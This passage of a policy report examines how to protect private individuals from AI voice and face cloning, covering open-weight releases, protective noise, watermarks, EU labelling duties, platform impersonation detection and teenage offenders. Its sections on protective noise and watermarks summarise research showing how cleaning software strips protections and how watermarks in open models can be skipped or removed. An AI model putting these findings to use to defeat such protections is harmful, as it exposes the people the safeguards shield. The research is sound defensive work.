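The May 2025 ban went much further, covering all models of real people on the site. Ghosh and colleagues had stopped collecting data four months earlier. They propose repeating the study, with their figures as the baseline, to find out whether the ban changed what users do or was only symbolic.

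Some of its limits arise because users keep the files they download. By the end of 2024 people had downloaded the "Celebrity" models 14.9 million times. Anyone who has a copy can upload it to another site, much as OpenEnsemble did with Pocket TTS, and users may move to wherever the models are. Even so, Civitai was by far the largest catalogue that Hawkins and colleagues found. People who used to find a model with one search now have to know where else to look, and many casual users won't bother.

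The ban does less for private individuals, because few of them were in the catalogue. The threat to them comes from the base model and the guides that explain how to adapt it, neither of which depicts a real person. Banning such guides would also affect everyone who trains a model on a drawing style or a product, and the same instructions are on YouTube.

The ban would help a private individual only when an offender wants a model of her and can't make one himself. He can no longer openly order one on the biggest site for about five dollars. Such orders may have been rare because he would have had to post her photos in public.

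### Why developers release weights anyway

Open models have made most of the independent research on protection possible. Lee and colleagues could test speaker unlearning on F5-TTS because anybody can download it, and other teams did the same for faces with Stable Diffusion and Arc2Face. If every speech model ran only on company servers, the public would have to rely on the companies' own claims about how well their safeguards worked. Kyutai says its smaller model is mainly for scientific comparison, and it needed a model that can clone because researchers compare models partly on similarity to a sample.

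Open models are also cheap, and some run on a phone. In *Custom Voices With Qwen3-TTS*, Ronacher (2026) describes a dungeon game he is building with his children. He wanted a narrator that didn't sound like the standard AI voices, and he demonstrated the software by cloning his own voice from 28 seconds of a conference talk. This use is harmless, but it's less convincing as an argument for releasing cloning without restrictions, since a hosted service could have confirmed his consent in a minute.

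He may not have needed to clone anyone. Qwen3-TTS comes as separate models, including one that invents a voice from a written description and another with nine built-in speakers. Alibaba could have published those two and kept back the one that clones. But an invented voice has to sound the same in every scene, and one of the official ways to achieve that is to generate a clip and then clone the voice from it. Leaving out the cloning model would therefore have made the release less useful even to honest users who never wanted to copy a real person.

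Privacy is a stronger argument for open weights. A hosted service must receive a recording to clone a voice, and it then holds biometric data that it could leak or misuse. Slator reports that Mistral promotes running Voxtral on a customer's own machines when data control or regulation matters. A hospital could use an open model to restore a patient's voice without sending recordings to another company. That patient is also a private individual, and her interest in keeping her recordings within the hospital deserves some weight against the interests of people whose voices others might clone.

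The two interests conflict only over cloning from a sample. Withholding an encoder protects people when nothing equally good is free, as may have been true for French in July 2025. For English, an offender could already download CSM, so Kyutai's decision to withhold its encoder mostly inconvenienced people who would have had consent. Developers who are ahead of the free models can still protect people by waiting, though the evidence from speech suggests that the delay would last only months.

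## Protective noise and watermarks

A developer can't control what people do with a model on their own computers, but protective noise and watermarks can still offer some protection. A person adds protective noise to photos or recordings before sharing them so that a model copies them badly. A developer adds a watermark to a model's output so that software can later recognise it as synthetic.

### How protective noise works

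Protective noise is a small change δ to a photo or recording x. To spoil zero-shot cloning, software searches for the change that moves the encoder's output as far as possible:

maximise ‖E(x + δ) − E(x)‖, with no entry of δ larger than ε

E is the encoder, the double bars measure the distance between its two outputs, and ε is the most any number in the file may change. Colour values in a photo run from 0 to 255, and researchers often set ε at 16, so a value of 120 can become anything from 104 to 136. The software works out whether raising or lowering each value would increase the distance, then moves each one a small step in that direction. It repeats this process, pulling back any value that passes the limit.

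In the simplified example from the first section, a woman's recording had the embedding (3, 4, 0) and a stranger's had (3, 0, 4). Successful protective noise would shift her recording's embedding towards the stranger's, although people would still hear her voice. A cloning model would then produce a voice closer to the stranger's.

Noise against fine-tuning has to survive training, so its formula has two parts:

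max over δ of [ min over θ of L(x + δ; θ) ], with the same limit on δ

Here θ is the model's weights and L is its training error. The inner part represents someone training the model as well as possible on the protected photos, and the outer part is the search for noise that leaves the error large even then. Solving this exactly would require repeating the training for every candidate change. Yang, Cao and colleagues (2025) explain in *Towards Robust Defense against Customization via Protective Perturbation Resistant to Diffusion-based Purification* that designers usually maximise the training error directly.

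Both methods rely on a model for their calculations, and the person sharing the photo doesn't know which model an offender will use. That person also can't improve the noise once the file is online, while the offender can wait for better tools.

### Protected recordings

Fan, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran the main test for voices in *De-AntiFake*. They applied three kinds of protective noise to recordings of 25 speakers and cloned the voices with six systems. They used only cases in which a clone of the unprotected recording had fooled at least one of two speaker verification programs. They measured how often clones of the protected recordings still fooled the programs, before and after software cleaned the recordings. The ranges below show the results for the two programs.

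| Protective noise | Not cleaned | Best existing cleaner | The researchers' own cleaner |
|---|---|---|---|
| AntiFake | 15–16% | 40–45% | 66–76% |
| AttackVC | 11% | 73–78% | 75–86% |
| VoiceGuard | 4% | 66–71% | 72–83% |

Cleaning therefore undid most of the protection. In a separate test, the researchers designed noise with full knowledge of their cleaner, but more than 80% of the clones still passed one of the programs. Twenty listeners also found that cleaning made the clones sound more like the real speakers. *TTS-Guard* (2026), a paper on proving who owns a speech model, reports that the same cleaning cut AntiFake's protection rate from 0.97 to 0.41.

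Even the "not cleaned" column overstates how well the noise protects a voice, because the noise's designers mostly knew which cloning system they were up against. AntiFake was used without that knowledge on two of the six systems, and 33% to 46% of the clones passed even without cleaning. Someone protecting a voice message at home wouldn't know which system a cloner would use either.

Jin, Liao and colleagues (2026) got a more encouraging result in *RVCBench*, which tested 18 open voice-cloning models. One family of protective noise, SafeSpeech, made most of the models noticeably worse at copying the speaker, and a standard tool for removing background noise did not restore the clones to their normal quality. The two studies are compatible, because Fan and colleagues built their cleaner to remove protective noise, whereas the tool in *RVCBench* is designed to remove sounds such as traffic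 and room echo. Protective noise may stop someone who tries only ordinary audio software, until a purpose-built cleaner becomes easy to get.

Newer defences reportedly last longer. *Silence-the-Mimic* (2026) reports that speaker checks still rejected more than 90% of clones after each of four cleaning operations. The test used one cloning model, and all four operations were simple signal processing, a type of cleaning that Fan and colleagues describe as easy to use but ineffective. The method takes one to two seconds per recording, compared with 31 to 80 seconds for VoiceGuard, so it might suit a phone app.

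*SceneGuard* (2025) argues that imperceptible changes are inherently fragile, so it adds audible background sound that fits the scene. The drawback is that the person's friends would hear it too. Jin and colleagues' results give the approach some support, since ordinary background noise also made many of the models they tested perform worse.

### Protected photos

Zhao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Purify Once, Edit Freely*, tested six kinds of protective noise for photos on 2,100 editing tasks involving celebrity portraits, objects and animals. All six were designed against one image editor, Stable Diffusion 1.5. For every task, they compared the edit of the protected photo with the same model's edit of the original. They measured closeness in decibels, where three more decibels mean about half the squared error between the two pictures.

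Edits of the protected photos scored between 13.8 and 16.0. Cleaning the photos with the researchers' best method raised the scores to between 17.5 and 19.4, which corresponds to removing roughly half to nearly three-quarters of the error. Edits of unprotected photos that had only been through ordinary file compression scored 22.2, so the cleaning did not restore everything. But a cleaned photo can be edited any number of times, so the researchers call the failure "purify once, edit freely".

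The noise also worked well against a model closely related to the editor it was designed for. On Stable Diffusion 2.0, edits of the uncleaned photos scored between 13.9 and 15.7, about as badly as on version 1.5. The protection failed when a model with a different architecture rebuilt the photo before it was edited. Zhao and colleagues point out that someone could defeat the protection unintentionally, just by using a different editing tool.

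Software can remove the noise partly because the noise is regular. In *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models*, Martin, Chan and Ma (2025) analysed Glaze and Nightshade, two tools that artists use against AI imitation, and found structured patterns closely tied to the content of each picture. A program can learn to recognise such patterns and subtract them. Stronger noise would be harder to remove, but the noise in Zhao and colleagues' test already distorted the photos significantly, and they suggest it was about as strong as people would realistically use.

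Protective noise can make photos easier to edit in one respect. In *Is Perturbation-Based Image Protection Disruptive to Image Editing?*, Tang, Ayambem and colleagues (2025) applied a protection method called PhotoGuard to more than 8,000 everyday photos. Depending on the prompt and the scoring method, edits of 54% to 68% of the protected photos matched the written request at least as well as edits of the originals. Their explanation is that image generators replace noise with whatever the prompt describes, so added noise gives the prompt more influence. The scores measure how well the picture fits the words, not whether a person in the photo is still recognisable, which matters more to someone afraid of being cloned.

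Yang and colleagues tested how well protective noise guards photos against fine-tuning after they have been cleaned. They added noise to four photos of each of 50 celebrities, cleaned the photos and fine-tuned an image generator on them. With four older kinds of noise, the generated faces had an average similarity to the real person of 0.64 to 0.67, only slightly below the 0.69 for unprotected photos. Their own method, AntiPure, targets the cleaning software instead of the generator, so that cleaning leaves damage in the photos. It lowered the similarity to 0.61.

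That is a small gain, and AntiPure requires full access to the cleaning software. Yang and colleagues accept that it may not disguise the person's identity, but say that the pictures have enough flaws for people to tell they are fake. This would help someone accused of something because of a fake picture, but it would help much less with a fake nude, which can humiliate someone even if everybody knows it is fake.

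### When the model's maker takes part

A photo's owner can change only the photo, but a developer can also change how a model responds to it. *GuardDoor* (Zeng, Cao and Lin, 2025) proposes that photo owners send their pictures to the developer, who returns copies with an invisible mark. The developer also trains the model to produce a useless result, such as a black image, when given a marked photo.

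The mark is the faint pattern that an autoencoder leaves behind when it compresses a picture and rebuilds it. The pattern depends on the content of each picture, so an offender can't work it out from one photo and subtract it from another. The developer then retrains only the model's image encoder, using a loss with two parts:

L = L_normal + α · L_marked, with α = 0.5

L_normal is small when the model can still encode and rebuild an unmarked photo correctly. L_marked is small when the encoder gives a marked photo nearly the same representation as a black image, which leaves the rest of the model with nothing useful to edit.

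Zeng and colleagues tested GuardDoor on Stable Diffusion 2.1 with 400 faces and paintings. They asked a language model to rate the protection from 0 to 10, based on how different and how poor the edits were. Without cleaning, GuardDoor scored 9.98 and PhotoGuard scored 5.6. After five kinds of cleaning, GuardDoor scored between 7.2 and 9.6 and PhotoGuard between 4.1 and 5.4. On a separate collection of faces, GuardDoor's lowest score was 6.3. GuardDoor withstands cleaning better than ordinary noise because the model has learned to respond to its mark, and even a weakened mark can trigger that response.

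In *Defending Unauthorized Voice Cloning with Watermark-Aware Codecs*, Zhao, Meng and colleagues apply a similar idea to speech. They train open speech models to reject watermarked reference samples, so a person could watermark a recording before posting it.

In both cases the protection depends on the developer, because the mark has no effect on a model that hasn't been trained to respond to it. Adding GuardDoor to one company's image editor would not affect a competitor's editor, or copies of an open model that people downloaded before the change. Someone running an open-weight model could also retrain the encoder to ignore the mark. Such a scheme suits a hosted service best, since customers can't replace the model, but a hosted service could refuse marked photos without training the model to respond to them.

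### Samples that already exist

These defences work only on files that someone treated before an offender got hold of them. That suits professional photographers and voice actors, who decide when to publish their work. Most private individuals have already posted years of untreated pictures, and colleagues, relatives, schools and sports clubs have posted more. One old holiday video with a few seconds of speech can make later precautions useless.

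People can't add protective noise to samples they never handle. Eric Eiswert, the principal of Pikesville High School, had no chance to add it to the conversation that Dazhon Darien recorded in his office.

A social platform could do far more than its users by marking every photo at upload. GuardDoor takes 0.031 seconds per photo, so a machine like the one used in the test could mark a million in under nine hours. The platform could also mark photos it already hosts, but not copies people have saved. Owners could still edit the unmarked originals on their phones. But the platform would need agreements with the developers of editing tools, and offenders could turn to tools whose developers had not agreed.

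Protective noise is still worth using if it is free, since it may stop a classmate who would give up after trying one app. But it can also make people feel safer than they are, and someone who posts more photos because an app has "protected" them may become easier to clone.

### Reading a watermark

A watermark doesn't stop a model from copying anyone. It makes the copy easier to recognise, and sometimes to trace.

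*Multi-bit Audio Watermarking* (2025) describes one way to hide a message in sound. A neural network φ reduces a clip A to a list of numbers. The designers choose a fixed direction v for each bit of the message. Before releasing the clip, software changes it slightly until the list falls on the correct side of every direction. A detector later recovers each bit from a sign:

bit i = sign( φ(A) · v_i )

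Suppose the list is (3, −1, 2) and the directions are (1, 1, 0) and (0, 1, −1). The products are 3 − 1 = 2 and −1 − 2 = −3, so the first bit is positive and the second is negative. If compression changes the list to (2.5, −1.2, 1.9), the products become 1.3 and −3.1. Their signs are unchanged, so the message is too. A stronger change could push the first product below zero and flip the first bit.

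An unmarked clip also produces signs, so the message has to be long enough to make a chance match unlikely. If each sign is equally likely, an unmarked clip has about a 1 in 4.3 billion chance of matching a particular 32-bit code. If a company gave each of a million customers their own code, the chance of wrongly linking an unmarked clip to one of them would be about 1 in 4,300. That chance is low enough to start an investigation, but not to convict anyone.

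To trace the Pikesville recording with such a code, the police would have had to know which company's detector to use. The code also would not have stopped the clip from reaching two teachers by email.

A missing watermark doesn't show whether a clip is real or cloned, because real recordings don't have one and neither do clips from many cloning tools. Investigators then have to rely on detectors that look for traces of synthesis, and these do poorly on some of the newer models. Jin and colleagues ran nine detectors on clones from 18 open models. The median equal error rate was 0.7% for OZSpeech, the easiest model to detect, but 41% for the free voice cloner Qwen3-TTS. Guessing would give a rate of 50%.

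### Watermarks in open models

Kyutai, the Paris lab that withheld the voice encoder of its main speech model, released a smaller model with voice cloning and no watermark. It says it left out the watermark because users can easily switch one off in an open model, and because in early experiments its own codec, software that compresses and rebuilds sound, removed every watermark that existing speech systems use.

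Most systems add the watermark in a separate step after the model generates the audio, and *Latent Watermarking of Audio Generative Models* (2024) points out that people who run the code themselves can skip that step. The paper proposes training the generator so that its output carries the watermark from the start. This is harder to avoid, but further training may weaken a watermark trained into the model's weights, as it can weaken other safeguards.

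The second reason is now weaker. *DuraMark* (2026) hides its message in the length of syllables, which tends to survive when software rebuilds the sound. Its detector found the mark more than 95% of the time after a range of codecs and other processing, while three older watermarks failed or became unreliable. Listeners rated the marked speech 4.04 out of 5 for naturalness, compared with 4.35 for real speech. *Cross-Codec Robustness in Speech Watermarking* (November 2026) trained watermarks to withstand two efficient codecs, including one from Kyutai, and reports promising results on codecs not used in training.

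Resemble AI has chosen differently from Kyutai. By default, its open speech model watermarks everything that users generate on their own machines, according to *Chatterbox Multilingual v3 TTS with embedded watermarking for 25 languages* (2026). The company sells detection software, so it benefits when more audio carries marks. A default watermark can still catch offenders who don't know about it or don't bother to remove it. On a hosted service, customers can't switch the watermark off, and the operator can link the watermark to an account.

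### Duties to mark and label

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable form. Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) gives the compliance dates as 2 August 2026 for new systems and 2 December 2026 for those already on the market.

A voluntary code sets out how companies can comply. Signatories to its section for providers include OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and Black Forest Labs, according to CADE's *EU transparency code for AI-generated content signed by 190 signatories*. PPC Land's *Google signs EU AI code as advertisers face 3% turnover fines* (2026) reports that Google referred to its work on C2PA when it signed. C2PA is a standard for attaching a signed record of a file's origin. The record is easy to read, but it is lost when someone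 takes a screenshot. An image watermark is part of the picture, so it may survive a screenshot.

At present, a victim who doesn't know which company's AI made a clip might also have to try one company's detector after another. Paul, Weiss' *EU finalises transparency rules for AI-generated content* gives 2 February 2027 as the start date for duties on the interoperability of watermark detection. These duties should make it easier to check a clip from an unknown source.

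The marking duty applies to AI systems, not to models on their own, so a website that builds a cloning service on somebody else's model must mark its output. William Fry's *AI Act Articles 50(1) and 50(2) Transparency Obligations* adds that open-source systems are not exempt, but that the Commission's guidelines only encourage developers who supply only a model to build in marking. A developer can therefore publish the weights for a voice cloner without building in a watermark, and a user who runs them at home may produce unmarked clips.

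The Act also requires visible labels on deepfakes, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026). That duty falls on deployers, a category that includes an advertising agency using a synthetic presenter but not a private user who fakes his former partner's voice out of spite.

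## How social platforms deal with impersonators

Clones often do their damage on social platforms, where classmates, customers and strangers can find them. Social media companies have spent about two decades fighting a simpler kind of copy, accounts that use someone else's name and photo. These accounts take no AI to make, but they pose much the same problem as a cloned voice or face, because the company has to tell the copy from a person it doesn't know.

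### From sign-up to removal

Most platforms let people open an account without proving who they are. Goga, Venkatadri and Gummadi (2015) call such accounts "weak identities" in *The Doppelgänger Bot Attack*. They are easy to open and offer some anonymity, but they also let people pose as somebody else, so platforms have to look for impostors in other ways.

Platforms start checking at sign-up, where software tries to recognise programs that open accounts in bulk. MSPoweruser's *LinkedIn blocked 19.5 million fake accounts from being created* reports that in 2019 LinkedIn acted on 21.6 million fake accounts and stopped 90% of them at registration. These checks work well against someone opening thousands of accounts, but a teenager who opens one account in a classmate's name, on his own phone, looks like any other new user.

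Once accounts are open, software groups them by shared behaviour. Gen Digital, a security company, lists five signals: shared internet addresses, similar timing, similar content, traces of automation and links between accounts. One fake account may look normal, but 500 accounts that joined through the same connection within an hour and follow the same people do not. The platform can then remove the whole group. Meta (2026) told a British parliamentary committee that in the first half of the year it had broken up six networks from Iran, Russia, China and Pakistan, with about 1,450 Facebook accounts and 704 Instagram accounts in total. Gen Digital warns that a technique may identify one network but fail completely on another.

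Platforms can also compare profiles to find accounts that share a name, a photo or a biography, but namesakes, fan pages and people with two accounts produce matches too.

If software misses a copy, the platform depends on someone reporting it. When Goga and colleagues wrote their paper, most platforms could not detect impersonators automatically and relied on victims to report them. Victims often found out only after the copy had damaged their reputation.

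Proof of identity is the most direct check, but platforms use it sparingly. BroBible's *Meta Announces Removal Of 11M Facebook And Instagram Scam Accounts* reports that Meta wants verified advertisers to bring in 90% of its advertising income by the end of 2026, up from 70%. That should make it harder to run a scam advert under a false name, but it does not affect accounts that never buy adverts. Asking every user for documents would stop many impostors, but it would also shut out people who have no documents or have good reason to stay anonymous.

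### Billions of removals

The platforms publish large numbers. Meta's figures come from its *Report March 2026* (2026), a filing under the EU's code on disinformation, and from its evidence to the British committee. Associated Press of Pakistan's *TikTok removes 184 mln videos globally, 22.5 mln in Pakistan* (2026) covers TikTok worldwide, and Hutchinson's *TikTok US shares second-quarter account enforcement data* (2026) covers the separate American company.

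| Platform and period | Fake accounts removed | Other figures |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook, July–September 2025 | 692 million | Fakes made up about 4% of daily users |
| Facebook, October–December 2025 | 1.1 billion | 99.9% found before any report; fakes made up about 5% of daily users |
| TikTok worldwide, January–March 2026 | 86.3 million | |
| TikTok in the US, April–June 2026 | 14.6 million | 64.8 million spam accounts stopped before creation |

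An estimate of 5% means about 50 million fake accounts that Meta has not removed for every billion people who use Facebook on a given day. Earlier in 2025 the estimate was 3% and then 4%, but Meta (2025) calculated those figures as shares of monthly users, so part of the rise may come from the change of method.

LinkedIn's figures are harder to compare with the others. Make Tech Easier (2022) reported that the company had stopped 96% of fake accounts in the second half of 2021. A reader commenting on Schneier on Security's *LinkedIn Job Scams* (2025) quoted a newer figure from LinkedIn's transparency page, which said automated defences had removed 97.1% of fake accounts. Social Media Today (2026) reported that LinkedIn detected 46% more inauthentic activity in the EU in the first half of 2026 than in the previous six months. That category includes automated comments as well as fake profiles,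 and the rise could mean more abuse, better detection or both.

The totals also depend on whether a company stops fake accounts at sign-up or removes them later. Meta leaves blocked sign-ups out of its count, whereas LinkedIn's 2019 total consisted mostly of them. TikTok (2022) reported that in the second quarter of 2022 it had begun hiding its enforcement from offenders so that they could not learn how its detection worked. As a result, it blocked fewer spam accounts at sign-up and removed more fake accounts later. Someone looking only at the removals could have concluded that TikTok's fake-account problem was growing.

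### What the figures leave out

None of these numbers measures how many accounts impersonate private individuals, or how many of those accounts platforms miss. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* gives a single total for fake accounts, which includes both accounts created to break the rules, such as one impersonating a school secretary, and personal profiles that represent a business or a pet.

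The 99.9% is easy to misread. It is the share of removed accounts that Meta found before anyone reported them:

share found first = found by Meta / (found by Meta + removed after a report)

This formula doesn't count copies that Meta never finds and nobody reports, and copies that people do report hardly affect the result. One tenth of a per cent of 1.1 billion accounts is 1.1 million accounts in three months. If 500,000 of those were copies of private individuals, and Meta's software had found no such copies itself, the published figure would still be 99.9%.

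Impersonators are hard to see in the huge totals of fake accounts that platforms remove. PPC Land's *Facebook banned 3.5 billion fake accounts in 2025, VAB analysis finds* (2026) reports an advertising trade body's count of the accounts Facebook removed that year, which exceeds the platform's roughly three billion monthly users. Most of the removed accounts can't have lasted long, and Meta says it often detects fakes within minutes of their creation. Accounts that software can recognise so quickly are probably mass-produced, unlike a careful imitation of one person by someone who knows her.

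Meta does sometimes count accounts by the harm they do. In December 2026, Meta (2026) announced that it had removed more than 1.8 million accounts in three months on suspicion of sextortion, in which offenders threaten to publish someone's intimate pictures. The company could reasonably say that it can't do this for every account, since Meta's *Our Policies Against Scams and Fraud* (2026) points out that it doesn't always know what a fake account would have been used for. That is a good reason for an account that lasted five minutes, but a poor one for accounts removed after an impersonation report, because the person reporting has explained whom the account copies.

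### Copied profiles on Twitter

Outside researchers have partly filled this gap. Goga and colleagues studied Twitter, now called X, and expected to find mostly copies of celebrities. For each of 1.4 million randomly chosen accounts, they used Twitter's search to find up to 40 accounts with the most similar names, which gave 27 million pairs.

Nearly all of the pairs with similar names were namesakes. Goga and colleagues paid online workers to judge samples, and the workers thought that only 4% of these pairs showed the same person, compared with 98% of those whose photo or biography was also similar. The researchers kept only the close matches, 18,662 pairs in all, although this rule missed about a third of the pairs that a looser one would have found.

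They then had to tell copies apart from second accounts run by the same person. If one account followed, mentioned or reposted the other, they assumed both had the same owner, since a victim who knew about a copy would have reported it. They checked the remaining pairs every week for three months. When Twitter suspended only one account in a pair, they treated that account as the copy. These two steps gave them 166 copies and 2,010 pairs with a single owner, and left 16,486 pairs undecided.

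Six victims accounted for half of the 166 copies, so the researchers counted each victim once, which left 89 cases. Only three involved a celebrity or another popular account, and 70 of the victims had fewer than 300 followers. Only two cases involved a copy that had interacted with people who knew the victim, as a fraudster posing as a friend would.

The other copies seem to have had little to do with the people they imitated. The researchers started from four of the fakes, worked outwards through their followers, and found 16,408 cases of copying among 142,000 accounts, nearly a thousand times the rate in the random sample. These fakes tended to follow the same accounts. A checking service could assess some of the accounts they followed most, and 40% of those appeared to have bought followers. The operators were probably selling followers, and they copied ordinary people because a real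 person's photo and biography make a fake harder to recognise as spam.

On Twitter, strangers impersonated private people in bulk, with no grudge against them. The typical victim had 73 followers and had posted 181 times. The copies could still cause harm. For example, a fake account for one technology company posted that it had been a stripper in a past life. Twitter took an average of 287 days to suspend the copies it caught, and the others lasted longer.

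### Telling the copy from the person

Judging each account by itself worked badly. Goga and colleagues trained software to recognise copies from a single account's history, such as its followers and how often it posted. At its strictest useful setting, it caught 34% of copies and wrongly flagged 0.1% of genuine accounts. Applied to the random sample, it would have found about 40 copies and wrongly flagged 1,400 genuine accounts, because even a small error rate produces many mistakes across so many accounts.

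People did no better at spotting copied accounts. Online workers who saw 50 copies one at a time, mixed with genuine accounts, recognised nine. Another group, who saw each copy beside the profile it imitated, recognised 18. Facebook's newer alerts about suspicious friend requests, which BroBible mentions, could likewise show people any other account with the same name and face.

Software also detected impersonators better when it could compare both accounts. In every pair that Goga and colleagues labelled, the copy was the newer account, so the creation date alone identified the impostor. Determining whether either account was an impostor took more evidence. Two accounts with the same owner usually shared some followers and contacts, while a copy and its victim almost never did. Copies also resembled their victims more closely than people's second accounts resembled their first, because few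 people make their two profiles match. By combining such signals, the software detected 90% of the copies and wrongly flagged 1% of the pairs with the same owner.

The software flagged 1,863 of the 16,486 undecided pairs. If the 1% error rate held, at most about 165 of those were mistakes, which would mean that Twitter's three months of suspensions had caught only about one copy in eleven. This estimate is rough because the software had learned almost entirely from the follower-selling network and may have been less accurate elsewhere. Twitter's later decisions give the estimate some support. By the following May, Twitter had suspended 5,857 of the 10,894 copies that the software flagged across both collections of accounts.

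The method has two serious weaknesses against a personal enemy. First, a former friend who wants to humiliate a woman will follow her friends and colleagues, and the software treated shared contacts as a sign of an honest second account. Goga and colleagues note that shared contacts can also indicate an attack on the victim's circle, but they had too few such cases for the pattern to show. Second, the method needs an original account to compare with the fake one. A teacher who has never joined the platform has none, and if she joins later to complain, her account will be the newer one.

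### The famous and everyone else

Later research has mostly turned to well-known people. Zarei, Farahbakhsh and Crespi (2020), in *Impersonation on Social Media*, collected 2,200 impersonators on Instagram, all from three communities around verified accounts, and sorted them into bots and fans. *Detection of Misbehaviors in Clone Identities on Online Social Networks* (2020) acknowledges that ordinary people are cloned as well, but excludes them because "their reach and impact is mostly limited to the victim alone". That is a fair choice for a study of how false statements spread, but it leaves out the people who have nobody else to notice the copy.

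*Username Squatting on Online Social Networks* (2024) studies accounts on X whose usernames differ slightly from someone else's. Many also used a similar photo and display name. Users mentioned these accounts by mistake hundreds of thousands of times, and X's search suggestions sometimes ranked them above the real accounts, so a platform can unintentionally help impostors. The researchers' detector scored 94% on a measure that combines the share of fakes it catches with the share of its alarms that are correct.

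TipRanks' *Meta Removes 10 Million Fake Profiles as It Cracks Down on Spam* (2025) reports that in the first half of 2025 Meta removed about ten million profiles impersonating well-known content creators. Meta's enforcement report does not give a comparable count of profiles impersonating people without an audience.

Commercial motives probably explain some of this difference, since popular creators bring in viewers and can take their work elsewhere. But famous people are also easier to protect. There are few of them, and a well-known creator has an established account that the platform can trust as the original, while nothing on the account of a woman with 73 followers proves that it is hers.

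### What model developers can copy

A company that hosts a cloning service can group its customers much as a platform groups accounts, for example by a shared internet address or payment card. The Twitter results suggest that much of the demand for copies of ordinary people comes, or at least came in 2015, from strangers who want realistic fake identities. These customers need many faces or voices, so they leave a pattern that grouping can find, unlike a customer who clones one colleague.

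The advantage of comparing two accounts applies less directly to voice cloning. Software can detect signs of a fake profile, such as a recent creation date, but a recording uploaded to a cloning service is usually the victim's real voice and has no such signs. The closest equivalent is a consent check, which compares the recording with the customer. This is much less demanding than asking every user of a social network for identification, because it applies only to people who want to clone someone.

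AI developers find it harder than social platforms to get reports from victims. A person who finds a fake profile is already on the site that can remove it, but the victim of a cloned voice first has to find out which company's software produced the clip. If a reported clip has a watermark, platforms could help by reading it and passing the complaint to the developer.

Platforms can also wait before deciding. Goga and colleagues left uncertain pairs undecided, and a platform can likewise keep watching a doubtful account and delete it a month later. Even a late removal helps a person whose next employer may search for her name. A hosted cloning service can stop a clone from producing anything new, but it cannot delete the clips a customer has saved, and a developer cannot recall a downloaded model. A developer therefore has to catch the abuse before handing over the clip or model, with less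 evidence than a platform gathers in a week.

A developer's mistakes do less harm than a platform's. Someone whose account is wrongly deleted can lose years of photos and contacts, and this happens often enough to matter. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts the accuracy of its enforcement at around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, averaged over all kinds of violation. Constantin (2026), in *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts*, reports that people who appeal often end up dealing with more AI. TikTok had to restore about 6.3 million videos after appeals in the second quarter of 2026, roughly 3% of those it had removed, according to allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026). An honest customer whom a cloning service refuses usually only has to record the sentence again, so developers can set stricter thresholds than a platform would risk.

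TikTok's practice of hiding its enforcement could also be useful, because telling a customer exactly which check he failed helps him pass it next time. But an honest customer who gets no explanation can't correct the problem. A sensible compromise would be to explain ordinary failures, such as poor audio, but not disclose the signals that link suspicious accounts.

Developers could publish more useful numbers than the platforms do. A count of blocked uploads, like a count of removed accounts, leaves out the cases the company missed. Developers could instead report how many people complained that a customer had cloned them, how many of those people were private individuals, and how long the company took to disable each clone. They could also test their consent checks with impostors every few months and report how many passed.

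## How bullies adapt to moderation

When a service refuses a clone or a platform closes a fake account, the offender may give up, try again or go somewhere else. Criminologists call switching to another tool, site or tactic "displacement". Displacement makes a developer's safeguards less effective, and how often it happens probably depends on who the offenders are and how badly they want the clone.

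### Pupils who make fakes of people they know

Some of the best figures on offenders come from surveys of American teenagers about sexual images. *Teens in the AI Era* (2026), a report by the nonprofit Common Sense Media, surveyed 1,314 people aged 13 to 17 in autumn 2025. Eight per cent said they had made AI sexual content (11% of boys and 4% of girls), and 13% said they knew someone who had. Of the 231 who had made it or knew someone who had, 63% said it showed themselves or people they knew.

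The 8% includes teenagers who only made pictures of fictional characters, so fewer than 8% have made a fake of a classmate. Common Sense Media (2026) discloses that its Youth AI Safety Institute, which released the survey, gets some of its funding from companies whose products it evaluates.

Thorn's *Deepfake Nudes & Young People* (2025) reports on a survey of 1,200 people aged 13 to 20 that the charity ran a year earlier. Only 2% said they had made a fake nude of somebody else. Thorn asked a narrower question, so the gap between 2% and 8% doesn't mean that the practice quadrupled in a year. Both surveys also rely on people admitting to something shameful and often illegal, so the true figures are probably higher.

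Thorn asked the 24 people who admitted it how they had done it. 71% had found the tools through social media, 53% through search engines, and 25% through a link from another person. Seventy per cent had downloaded an app from their phone's app store, though with so few people the true share could be anywhere from about half to nearly 90%. One 14-year-old boy said he wanted revenge for bullying, an 18-year-old woman said somebody had dared her, and others mentioned curiosity or arousal.

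These answers suggest that app stores, search engines and social networks could stop some offenders before they reach a model. Fowler reports in *Teens told us they're not just seeing AI nudes — they're making them* that in July 2026 San Francisco's city attorney demanded that Apple and Google remove 13 face-swapping apps. Fowler also describes an Iowa case in which boys used an "undressing" website on pictures of about 50 classmates. One of the girls found the boys' glances in the hallways so disturbing that she eventually switched to online schooling.

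Sexual images are only some of the deepfakes pupils encounter. *Hand in Hand*, a report by the American digital-rights group Center for Democracy & Technology, found that 36% of students had heard of a deepfake of someone connected with their school in 2024–25, but only 12% had heard of a sexual one. So about two-thirds of the students who had heard of a deepfake knew only of other kinds, which a service that refuses to undress people would not have stopped.

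Both figures were slightly lower than the previous year's 40% and 15%. The group surveyed roughly a thousand students, so chance could explain part of the drop. The survey also counts students who had heard of a fake, so a whole school could be reporting the same picture.

Most online bullying doesn't require a clone. ASIS International's *Cyberbullying Rates Continue to Climb for U.S. Teenagers*, which summarises 2025 research by the Cyberbullying Research Center, reports that 16% of American 13- to 17-year-olds have cyberbullied someone. A pupil who can't get a fake picture can still spread a rumour or an unflattering real photo. Blocking clones may therefore change the form of the abuse without ending it, though a rumour is easier to deny than a convincing recording.

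Teenagers also have practice at getting past weak checks. *Youth Perspectives on Online Safety, 2025* (2026), by the charity Thorn, surveyed 1,003 Americans aged 9 to 17 and found that 47% had used a platform before they were old enough. Among those who got round an age limit, 63% had given a false age and 19% had asked someone older to help set up the account. A checkbox confirming the speaker's consent is as easy to get past as a request for a birthday. A live voice check would stop both methods, because neither lying nor getting help from a friend would produce a voice that matches the recording.

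### Changing the words

Some of the clearest measurements of how people respond to moderation come from outside cyberbullying, in studies of vandalism on Wikipedia, hateful forums on Reddit and posts that encourage eating disorders.

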